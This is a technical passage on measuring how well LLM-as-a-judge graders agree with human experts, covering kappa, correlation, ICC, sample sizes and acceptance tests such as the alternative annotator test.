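| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 |

The grader ranks the reports in the same order as the expert but never gives a report the same score. Unweighted kappa is negative because chance alone would produce matches on 19 percent of reports. Quadratic weights give nearly full credit for a one-level miss, so weighted kappa is much higher. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction.

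A team that wants the best report would pick the same one using the grader's scores or the experts'. But if a report needs a 4 to be published, two reports qualify by the grader's scores and only one by the experts'.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) shows how much rho can leave out. Two small models scored the same material as human raters and had similarly low rhos, 0.26 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. But LLaMA's scores differed from the human ones by 27.7 points on average, and Qwen's by 18.6. LLaMA's scores were on average 23.0 points higher than the human ones, compared with 9.5 for Qwen, so most of LLaMA's error was leniency.

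Rho can also be fairly high when a grader's counts are too inaccurate to use. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) had a model look for errors in 52 summaries of psychiatric patients' hospital records. Human annotators upheld only 39 of the 262 errors the grader flagged, yet rho between the grader's and the annotators' error counts was 0.77. A hospital could use this grader to decide which summaries a clinician should check first, but not to report how many errors the summaries contain.

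The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) combines order and level in one figure. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between the raters. There are several versions. ICC(2,1) describes a single rater and counts a difference in strictness as error. For a grader and one set of expert scores on a large sample, it is close to:

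ICC(2,1) ≈ 2 × covariance / [variance of x + variance of y + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

The last term penalizes a grader for being stricter or more lenient than the experts. Without it, and with equal variances, the formula would reduce to Pearson's r. Quadratic weighted kappa differs slightly from ICC(2,1) on small samples and approaches it as the sample grows. For the four reports, ICC(2,1) is 0.77.

### Restricted range

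Rho also depends on how varied the sample is. Suppose experts rank ten reports without ties, and the grader gives the same ranking except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every report is one place off, and rho is 0.94. If only the best four reports are kept, each is still one place off, but rho falls to 0.60. The grader is no worse, but the remaining reports span a narrower range of quality, so the same mistakes disturb more of the order.

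A narrow range of scores can lower rho, as when evaluators draw the calibration sample only from strong systems or experts give nearly everything a 4. Adding some obviously terrible reports raises rho without improving the grader. The ICC has the same weakness. *Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis*, on ultrasound scoring of inflamed joints, notes that two ICCs can differ only because one group of patients was more varied than the other.

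This makes correlations from different studies hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that report a Pearson or Spearman correlation between grader and experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Some of that range may reflect how varied each study's material was. Evaluators can help readers by reporting rho with the spread of the experts' scores and the MAE, which doesn't depend on the spread in this way.

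### Ranking single answers and ranking whole systems

An evaluator can calculate rho over single answers or over the average scores of whole systems, and the second figure is usually higher. If a grader is typically off by 15 points on one answer and its errors are independent, its average over 100 answers is typically off by only 1.5 points. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias toward one system.

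Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same material. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and asked five models to make the same choices. The answers came from nine systems:

| Grader | Kappa on single comparisons | Rho over nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 |
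| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The kappas look very low partly because of the study's design. The sample contained no tied votes, so every tie a grader declared counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only a single vote from a member of the public, which is a much noisier standard than an expert label. Even so, two graders with kappas of about 0.3 reproduced the voters' ranking almost perfectly.

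A good ranking was therefore possible despite the low kappas, but not guaranteed. Han and Kim had preregistered the hypothesis that rankings would agree well even when agreement on single comparisons was poor. They required a median Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) above 0.8, but the result was 0.67.

Bias explains some of the difference. Opus and Sonnet scored Anthropic's systems higher than the voters did, and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. Haiku had a bias of about the same size against Anthropic's systems, but the voters had already placed those three systems at the bottom, so marking them down further barely changed the order. A grader can therefore have a high rho over systems and still have a large bias, which may start to matter when somebody adds a new system to the ranking.

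Nine systems are also very few data points. Han and Kim simulated graders that made as many errors as the real ones but at random, and the real graders' taus fell within the range of the simulated ones. The problem is worse with five systems, because if there are no ties, only a perfect match reaches the usual 5 percent significance level in a two-sided test. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports rhos of 0.63 and 0.67 between a grader's coherence scores and two human criteria over five models, and neither is statistically significant.

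Rho calculated from individual answers can also be unstable if the data are split into groups that are too small. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, calculated rho between graders and experts for each model and each type of task. It does not report rho for individual criteria because most had too few observations for a stable ranking.

### Five coefficients that are one number on pass/fail marks

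Software will calculate rho on pass/fail marks as readily as on graded scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) worked out what rho means for pass/fail marks in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. They first audited how 24 papers on model-based graders report agreement. They classed eleven as mainly about graded scores, seven as about comparisons between outputs, and only three as about pass/fail marks. Papers on graded scores often reported several correlations together, while the others mostly used accuracy, win rates, kappa or F1. The papers handled ties, invalid outputs and refusals in different ways and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

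On pass/fail marks, five popular coefficients are always equal: Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, the tie-corrected version of Kendall's tau (tau-b), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Phi is simply Pearson's r with a pass coded as 1 and a fail as 0, and the Matthews coefficient is the same formula under another name. In terms of the four counts:

phi = (both pass × both fail − only grader passes × only experts pass) / √(expert passes × expert fails × grader passes × grader fails)

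For the 100 research reports:

phi = (75 × 10 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 20 × 85 × 15) = 700 / 1,428 = 0.49

With binary labels, Spearman's rho equals phi because ranking only relabels the two values. The experts' 0s and 1s become 10.5s and 60.5s, and stretching or shifting a scale never changes Pearson's r.

Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. A pair counts for the grader if the grader and the experts put the two items in the same order, and against it if they put them in opposite orders. When the only grades are pass and fail, a same-order pair must combine a report that both sides passed with one that both failed, which gives 75 × 10 = 750 pairs. An opposite-order pair combines one report from each of the two types of disagreement, which gives 10 × 5 = 50. Tau-b divides the difference, 700, by a denominator that corrects for ties and is the same as phi's.

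A paper that lists r = 0.49, rho = 0.49 and tau-b = 0.49 on pass/fail marks has therefore reported one result three times. Rao and Callison-Burch worry that readers will take this for independent confirmation. The mistake is easy to make, but they haven't shown that it is common, since their audit doesn't identify a paper that made it on raw pass/fail marks. The equality doesn't hold for totals, such as those one audited system produces by adding up the answers to a list of yes/no questions.

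If either the grader or the expert gives every item the same mark, all five coefficients are undefined, as rho was for the program that passes everything. Rao and Callison-Burch want evaluators to report the counts for such criteria and mark the coefficient as not applicable, instead of dropping the criterion or entering a zero.

When several graders mark the same items, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) and Krippendorff's alpha are similarly redundant, because they differ only by a small-sample correction. With three graders, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001.

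### What the gap between kappa and phi shows

Kappa is not a sixth name for the same number. Written in terms of the four counts, kappa and phi have the same numerator apart from a factor of 2. Call the product of expert passes and grader fails A, and the product of grader passes and expert fails B. Kappa then divides by A + B, and phi divides by 2√(AB). The sum of two positive numbers is never smaller than twice the square root of their product, so kappa is never larger than phi in absolute size. The two are equal only if A equals B, which happens when the grader and the experts pass the same share of items. (If phi is zero, kappa is zero too, whatever the pass rates.)

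In the research reports, the pass rates are 85 and 80 percent, and kappa (0.48) and phi (0.49) are nearly equal. They differ more in the earlier example, where the grader passes 70 of 100 outputs and the experts pass 30. Kappa is 0.31 there, and phi is 0.43.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe this as kappa's penalty for different pass rates. The penalty is relative to phi, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that kappa can rise when the pass rates move apart. With agreement held at 60 percent, moving from equal pass rates to 70 and 30 percent raises both coefficients from 0.20, but raises phi more than kappa.

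The gap is a poor substitute for the pass rates. It can't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient, and even a difference of 40 percentage points between the pass rates produced a gap of only 0.12. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa with accuracy and the full table of counts, which already gives readers what they need to calculate the pass rates.

### "Cannot assess" verdicts

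Many graders may answer "cannot assess" when the output doesn't contain enough information to decide a criterion. Experts may do so too, often because the criterion itself is unclear for that item. Before calculating anything, the evaluator must decide what to do with these verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items, in which the human and the grader each answer "cannot assess" 20 times, ten of them on the same items:

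| Treatment | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out items with a "cannot assess" | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count "cannot assess" as a fail | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. Leaving out the items measures agreement only where both sides were willing to decide. Those items are probably easier than average, and a grader could improve its figure by declining the hard ones. Counting the verdict as a fail measures agreement on whether the output has been shown to pass, which may be what a strict approval process needs. But it treats a report that omits its main uncertainty the same as a report whose last pages the grader never received. Using a third category also measures whether the two sides agree on what can be judged.

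For the same reason, a kappa of 0.7 from a grader that declines 40 percent of items is not comparable with a kappa of 0.7 from one that declines 5 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch want the share of declined items reported as a separate result. They say a change in that share is often the first sign that a prompt has become unstable or the material has changed.

The five coefficients are also no longer all equal when there is a third category. Phi has no standard form for three categories. If "cannot assess" is scored halfway between fail and pass, Spearman's rho generally equals Pearson's r only when passes and fails are equally common. An evaluator who wants to give partial credit for near misses must also decide whether "cannot assess" is closer to a pass, closer to a fail or equally far from both, and should publish the weights.

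### Pooling criteria or averaging over them

A rubric with ten criteria applied to 100 reports yields 1,000 decisions. An evaluator can calculate one kappa from all of them, calculate a kappa for each criterion and average the ten, or turn each report's ten marks into an overall pass or fail and compare those.

Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria. Outputs meet the first criterion 80 percent of the time, and the grader's kappa on it is 0.9. Outputs meet the second criterion 5 percent of the time, and the grader's kappa on it is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but they say the pooled kappa would be about 0.85 because the first criterion dominates.

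The pooled figure can also mislead because it gives a grader credit for matching the overall pattern that outputs usually meet the first criterion and rarely meet the second. A program that passes every output on the first criterion and fails every output on the second, without reading any of them, has a kappa of zero on each. When the two criteria's decisions, which are equal in number, are pooled, the program matches the experts on 87.5 percent of them. Chance would give 50 percent, so its pooled kappa is 0.75.

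Real graders also agree with humans much more on some criteria than on others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compared three graders with a human consensus on seven criteria for replies to users with signs of psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across the graders, while kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team that cares most about one kind of failure needs the kappa for the criterion that covers it.

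Rao and Callison-Burch would report all three levels for any rubric with more than a few criteria. They add that grading errors tend to cluster within a report, because one misreading can cause wrong marks on several criteria. A margin of error that treats the 1,000 decisions as independent is therefore too narrow, and they suggest estimating it by resampling whole reports.

### Studies that report both order and agreement

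In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested graders separately for correlation and agreement with human annotators. Three trained annotators and 54 models scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The first step of the test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 models passed. The second step calculated each model's kappa with each annotator and compared the average to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.80. Of the 36 models, 27 also passed this step.

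Han, Titericz and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. Their example is a hypothetical grader that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the 54 real graders had such a large gap; every model's kappa was within 0.15 of its correlation. The nine models that failed only the second step had kappas from 0.71 to 0.75, just below or level with the weakest of those that passed. The argument for checking agreement is sound, but on this task, which had a reference answer and three scoring levels, the correlation had already identified most of the weak graders.

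The gap between rho and kappa was wider in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025). In this study, 18 models marked 6,081 student answers to programming assignments as incorrect, almost correct or correct, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Between pairs of models, rho ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89 and kappa from about 0.20 to 0.74. Even GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, had a rho of 0.85 but a kappa of 0.68.

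The models used the scale differently. GPT-4.1-nano gave 4,186 zeros and 264 half marks, while GPT-4o-mini gave 1,404 zeros and 3,096 half marks. Two such models can broadly agree on which answers are better and still give different marks to most of them. Part of the gap between kappa and rho arises because Jukiewicz used unweighted kappa. Weighted kappa would have made the comparison with rho fairer.

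None of these figures involve people. To compare the models with teachers, Jukiewicz used ICC(2,1), which ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.47 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The teachers' average mark was 0.73, while the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61, so the models may have ranked the answers well and merely been too strict.

The ICC formula and the published averages and standard deviations imply a Pearson correlation with the teachers of about 0.49 for Haiku and 0.32 for GPT-4.1-nano. This suggests that strictness accounts for a good part of GPT-4.1-nano's low ICC and almost none of Haiku's. For both models, most of the disagreement with the teachers was about which answers were better, and adding a constant to their marks would not have fixed that.

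### BenGER: several statistics for one grader

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, report several statistics and say which failure each one guards against. Their main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scores solutions to law exam cases from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. To check it, Nagl and colleagues had 45 solutions scored by people who couldn't see who or what had written them. Three reviewers from a pool of five scored each solution. The table compares the grader with the reviewers' average:

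| Statistic | Failure it guards against | 30 human-written solutions | 15 model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Scores that don't rise and fall together | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's rho | A wrong order | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute error | Scores far from the reviewers' | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Cohen's kappa | Disagreement over who passes | 0.60 | 0.40 |

On the human-written solutions, the grader's average score was only 0.01 points below the reviewers', so it was neither strict nor lenient overall. But its score on a typical solution was nearly 11 points too high or too low. These errors cancelled out in the average, so reporting only the average difference would have made the grader look almost perfect.

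Nagl and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 in their summary, both for the human-written solutions. The benchmark mainly ranks AI systems, so the column for model-written solutions is more relevant. Agreement there is weaker on all four statistics, and the estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 15 solutions.

The ICC in this study measures the reliability of the reviewers, not the grader. ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single reviewer, was 0.63. ICC(2,k), the reliability of an average over k raters, was 0.84 for the three reviewers together. The second follows from the first: 3 × 0.63 / (1 + 2 × 0.63) = 0.84. Nagl and colleagues treat these figures as a ceiling for the grader, since noise in the standard limits how closely any grader can be expected to track it. For their main decision, whether the model could stand in for a reviewer, they used a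 separate test designed for that purpose.

BenGER also shows that graders can rank systems similarly but disagree widely about how many solutions pass. Five other models scored the same solutions from 12 AI systems, and their rankings of the systems closely matched the main grader's, with rhos of 0.92 to 0.97. But at a pass mark of 50, the main grader passed 62 percent of the solutions on average, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58 percent, and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88 percent. All six graders would therefore give nearly the same answer about which system is best, but not about how often AI systems pass a German law exam.

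When Nagl and colleagues subtracted each grader's average leniency relative to the human reviewers, the range of pass rates narrowed from 58–88 percent to 46–62 percent. But the pass rate from Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 74 percent, well above the main grader's, to 46 percent, well below it. Subtracting an average can't correct a grader whose leniency varies with the quality or source of the work.

### Matching the statistic to the purpose

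*COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* reports a multi-round survey of experts in medical measurement, who settled on the ICC for continuous scores, weighted kappa for ordered scores and kappa for categories. Support for weighted kappa and kappa was modest, at 67 and 56 percent in the second round, because panelists found kappa hard to interpret and disliked its dependence on prevalence. They recommended publishing the raters' category totals alongside kappa.

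Rao and Callison-Burch likewise choose kappa for pass/fail marks and weighted kappa for ordered scores, but for continuous scores they consider the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all potentially useful. The ICC is the better main figure if anyone will read the scores at face value, because those three correlations ignore a constant difference in strictness. The table adds the two purposes that depend on what happens after scoring:

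| Marks or purpose | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail marks | Cohen's kappa for each criterion | The four counts and the share of "cannot assess" verdicts |
| Ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated | Exact agreement, average difference, and rho if the order will be used |
| Continuous scores, such as 0 to 100 | ICC for absolute agreement | Mean absolute error, average difference, and the spread of the experts' scores |
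| Ranking systems | Rho over the systems' average scores | The number of systems and any bias towards particular ones |
| Applying a threshold to scores | Kappa on the resulting passes and fails | Sensitivity, specificity and both pass rates at that threshold |

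## How many experts, how many items and what counts as good enough

To compare a grader with the experts as a group, a team needs one expert label for each output. Experts often disagree, so the team has to combine their marks into one label, and every way of doing this loses some information about how sure the experts were.

### From several marks to one label

Suppose three experts mark each report independently and the majority decides. If each expert is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on 97 percent of the reports (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). Voting doesn't correct errors that the experts share, such as when all three misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way.

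A majority label also doesn't show the margin of the vote. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) gives the example of two comments that get the same majority label, although the raters lean towards "toxic" much more clearly on one of them. The same information could be lost for the 100 research reports, where the grader and the agreed label differ on 15. The agreed labels would be the same whether the experts split two to one on 12 of those 15 or were unanimous on all 15. The grader has a more serious problem if they were unanimous, because in each split vote one expert sided with the grader.

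Adjudication settles disagreements by discussion or by a senior expert's ruling. It can correct mistakes that a vote would keep. If two of the three experts overlooked a sentence on page 14 that names the main uncertainty, the third can point it out. But a confident colleague can also talk the others out of a correct mark, and the final labels don't show which happened. Adjudication usually leaves unanimous mistakes in place, because nobody discusses a report that all the experts marked the same way.

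A team can avoid most of these losses by publishing each expert's original mark beside the final label. It also needs the original marks to measure human-human agreement, which is how much experts agree with one another on the same items. Using marks that experts have already discussed would make that agreement look much higher than it was.

### The margin of error around kappa

The kappa of 0.48 for the research reports is an estimate from one sample, and another 100 reports would give a somewhat different figure. A simple formula gives the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation:

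standard error ≈ √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n] / (1 − expected agreement)

standard error ≈ √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) / 0.29 = 0.12

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 0.24 to 0.72. On Landis and Koch's scale, that covers "fair" to "substantial". The standard error formula treats expected agreement as known exactly. A longer formula that also allows for sampling variation in the two pass rates gives a standard error of 0.11 and an interval from 0.26 to 0.71, so the simple one is good enough here.

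The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. The table assumes that the grader and the experts keep agreeing at the same rates. The last column uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, and depends only on the reports that the experts failed:

| Reports | Expert fails among them | 95% interval for kappa | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.14–0.82 | 0.24–0.76 |
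| 100 | 20 | 0.24–0.72 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.31–0.65 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.36–0.60 | 0.39–0.61 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.43–0.57 |

One hundred reports are enough to rule out a grader that does no better than chance, but estimating kappa to within 0.1 would take about 580 reports. A more even mix of passes and fails also makes the estimates more precise. In the balanced sample of 100, which had the same 15 disagreements, the interval for kappa runs from 0.56 to 0.84 and the interval for specificity from 0.71 to 0.92.

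### Several marks from one report

With ten criteria, 100 reports produce 1,000 marks, but the marks on one report are not independent. If a technical fault cuts off the last pages of five reports before they reach the grader, and the grader then wrongly fails each of them on eight criteria, it makes 40 errors in 1,000 marks, an error rate of 4 percent. A formula that treats the marks as independent gives an interval from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. But the 40 errors come from only five truncated reports, and another sample might contain two or nine. Treating each report as one observation gives an interval from 0.6 to 7.4 percent, about as wide as 126 independent marks would give.

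Resampling whole reports, as Rao and Callison-Burch suggest, deals with this problem and works for kappa as well as for error rates. A program draws 100 reports at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some reports appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn report keeps all its marks from the grader and the experts. The program calculates kappa on the drawn reports, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and gives the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. The interval is wider because all the marks in a report full of errors enter or leave the sample together. If several reports answer the same question, the program should draw questions instead.

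This procedure still treats the panel of experts as fixed, although a different panel might have given different marks. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a resampling method that also models variation between raters. Including that variation raised the p-values, so evaluators needed larger budgets to reach significance. The method works only if the data include the rater's identity for each mark, which public benchmarks often omit.

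### More experts or more reports

With money for 300 expert marks, a team can have one expert mark 300 reports or three experts mark 100. If the team only wants an average, such as a system's average score, spreading the marks is better. For N items with K raters each:

variance of the average = item variance / N + rater variance / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is constant. The first term grows with K, because more raters per item means fewer items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the corresponding result for rankings of systems. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

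*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible for the same budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) largely resolves the conflict, finding that the best split between the number of items and the number of responses per item depends mainly on the metric.

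Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models. For each item, the human raters and model A drew their answers from the same probabilities, while model B drew from probabilities mixed with noise. A good test should therefore find A closer to the humans. They fitted the simulation to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and looked for the smallest total at which the difference between the models was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

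One metric was accuracy, which compares only the most common answers. Another was total variation, which compares the full spread of answers, so it distinguishes a 51–49 vote from a unanimous one. The table gives the results with 30 percent noise in model B:

| Ratings | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
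| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, it generally worked best to have many items with one or two raters each. With 2,500 ratings in total on the toxicity data, the better model scored higher in 86 percent of simulations with one rater per item and 65 percent with ten. Majority votes smooth out noise in both models' answers, which narrows the gap between them, and having fewer items makes the result more variable.

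Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, say in their summary of it that the customary three to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice suits a team that wants to capture the range of opinion. For a comparison with the majority label, the simulations mostly favour fewer raters. Even for total variation, the case for many raters is weaker than it looks, because a budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers only about eight items, and one of the job-tweet results rests on a single item. At the same budgets, Pandita and colleagues' confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

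The simulations have not been tested on newly collected data, and they model crowds judging toxicity rather than specialists applying a rubric. Still, a pass/fail grader is usually compared with a single expert label, which is closest to the accuracy case. That favours few experts and many reports, but a team with only one expert per report can't measure agreement between experts. A reasonable split of 300 marks would be three experts on 50 reports and one expert on another 150, with the grader compared to individual experts on both parts.

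### The experts' own agreement as a bar

The simplest rule for accepting a grader is a fixed minimum, such as a kappa of 0.6. This rule ignores both kappa's dependence on prevalence and the difficulty of the criterion. A kappa of 0.6 is poor if experts reach 0.9 with each other, but very good if they reach only 0.4. The rule also doesn't specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach the minimum. For the research reports, the estimate of 0.48 is too low, but the data don't rule out a true value above 0.6.

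Many researchers therefore use human-human agreement as the bar, and some, including Nagl and colleagues with their German law exams, treat the reliability of the human marks as a ceiling. It makes sense as a bar, but a grader can exceed it. Suppose half of the reports deserve to pass, and each expert is right 90 percent of the time with independent errors:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
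| One expert with another | 82% | 0.64 |
| A grader as accurate as one expert, with one expert | 82% | 0.64 |
| The same grader, with the majority of three experts | 88% | 0.76 |
| A perfect grader, with one expert | 90% | 0.80 |
| A perfect grader, with the majority of three experts | 97% | 0.94 |

Errors by either expert can lower the agreement between two experts, while only the expert's errors can lower an expert's agreement with a perfect grader. In the table, a team that compares its grader with the majority (0.76) and its experts with one another (0.64) would wrongly conclude that the grader is better, although it is exactly as accurate as each expert. A fair comparison requires measuring the grader and the experts against the same kind of reference.

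A grader can also exceed human-human agreement by learning one person's habits. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read scanned exam answers and award marks for each criterion. The course examiner had marked all the answers. Two more faculty members independently marked 291 criteria from 72 answers, without seeing the examiner's or the models' marks. Quadratic weighted kappa for the three pairs of people was 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, averaging 0.55. The best single model reached 0.73 with the examiner, and its average error was 0.44 marks, compared with an average difference of at least 0.69 between any two people.

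Unlike the two faculty members, that model had trained on 1,483 of the examiner's marks from other answers. Without this training, the same model reached 0.60, and two others reached 0.51 and 0.48, about the same as the human pairs. Most of the trained model's margin over the human pairs therefore seems to come from learning how this examiner marks. This is useful if the university wants to use the examiner's marks as its standard. It doesn't show that the model has better subject knowledge than the two faculty members, who might have matched the examiner as closely after studying as many marked examples.

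The comparison also has a statistical weakness. Five trained systems scored above 0.67, the highest upper limit of the 95 percent intervals for the human pairs. Tonmoy and colleagues calculated those intervals by resampling single criteria, which they acknowledge ignores the dependence between marks on the same answer. Resampling whole answers would probably have widened the intervals, and fewer systems might have exceeded them. Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the overall figure doesn't show. The best model's kappa was 0.89 on one question and zero on another, which contributed only 12 marks.

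### The essay-scoring rule

Testing organisations faced the same decision when they began to score essays by computer. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service published a rule that combines a fixed minimum with a comparison to human raters:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa and correlation between machine and human | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from human-human agreement | No more than 0.10 |
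| Difference in average score, in standard deviations | No more than 0.15 |
| The same difference within any subgroup of test-takers | No more than 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.70 means that the machine's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.7² = 0.49). The minimum and the permitted drop catch different problems. If two humans correlate at 0.85 with each other and the machine correlates at 0.72 with them, the machine meets the minimum but falls too far below the humans. If the humans reach 0.62 and the machine 0.60, the machine is nearly as good as a person, but neither is reliable enough. The faculty members in the handwriting study also fell below this minimum.

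On pass/fail marks, quadratic weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa, so the research-report grader fails with 0.48. Its leniency is acceptable under the rule, because the pass rates differ by 0.05, which is 0.125 standard deviations of the experts' labels (the standard deviation is 0.40). For graders of AI output, the subgroups could be the systems under test, since a grader may favour some developers' models. The thresholds are conventions from educational testing and may not suit a grader whose wrong passes have very different consequences.

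### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the threshold on kappa with a direct question, which is whether the grader represents the group of experts about as well as one of its own members does. The test works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside and use the others as the reference.
2. For each report, find the share of the other experts whose mark matches the grader's, and the share whose mark matches that of the expert set aside.
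3. Count the share of reports on which the grader does at least as well as that expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly greater than the expert's share minus a tolerance, epsilon.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several related tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the proportion of experts against whom the grader wins. The grader passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

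Suppose three experts and a grader mark 100 reports, and the grader and the first expert are each compared with the other two experts. They match the other two equally well on 88 reports. On five, the grader agrees with the other two and the first expert doesn't, and on seven, the first expert agrees with them and the grader doesn't. The grader therefore does at least as well as the first expert on a 0.93 share of the reports, and the first expert does at least as well as the grader on a 0.95 share. With an epsilon of 0.2, the grader only has to show that its share exceeds 0.75, which it does easily. If it also wins against one of the other two experts, its winning rate is at least two thirds.

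Epsilon reflects how much cheaper the grader is than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They ask for at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The results depend heavily on epsilon. Of the four models they tested at different values, almost all passed on almost every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. The recommended values also give the most tolerance to graders that replace the most expensive people, who may be doing the work in which errors do the most harm.

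Three of the ten datasets had expert annotators. Without examples in the prompt, two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, passed the test on one of these, a set of ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, and no model passed on the other two. When the prompt included four examples, some models passed on the summaries dataset. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features related to colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

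The basic test is unreliable when most outputs get the same label. If three experts unanimously pass 95 of 100 reports and fail five, a program that passes everything without reading it will tie with whichever expert is set aside on 95 reports and lose on five. Its share of wins and ties is 0.95 against the expert's 1.00, so with an epsilon of 0.1 or 0.2 it counts as beating all three experts and passes the test. Calderon and colleagues saw something similar when a small model, Mistral-7B, rated the factual consistency of summaries. The experts gave the top score 89 percent of the time. Mistral gave it about as often and passed on this criterion, although its overall correlation with the experts was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight, and a team should do this whenever most outputs pass.

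*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that handles this case better and doesn't require the same experts to mark every item, as long as each item has at least three human marks. The test resamples the items, draws three human marks for each, and replaces one of them at random with the grader's mark. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and the mixed panel. By default, the grader may raise disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10 percent. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's must be above 0.56, with allowance for sampling error. With the unanimous experts, the margin would be zero and replacing one human mark with the program's would cut alpha from 1 to 0.48, so the program would fail.

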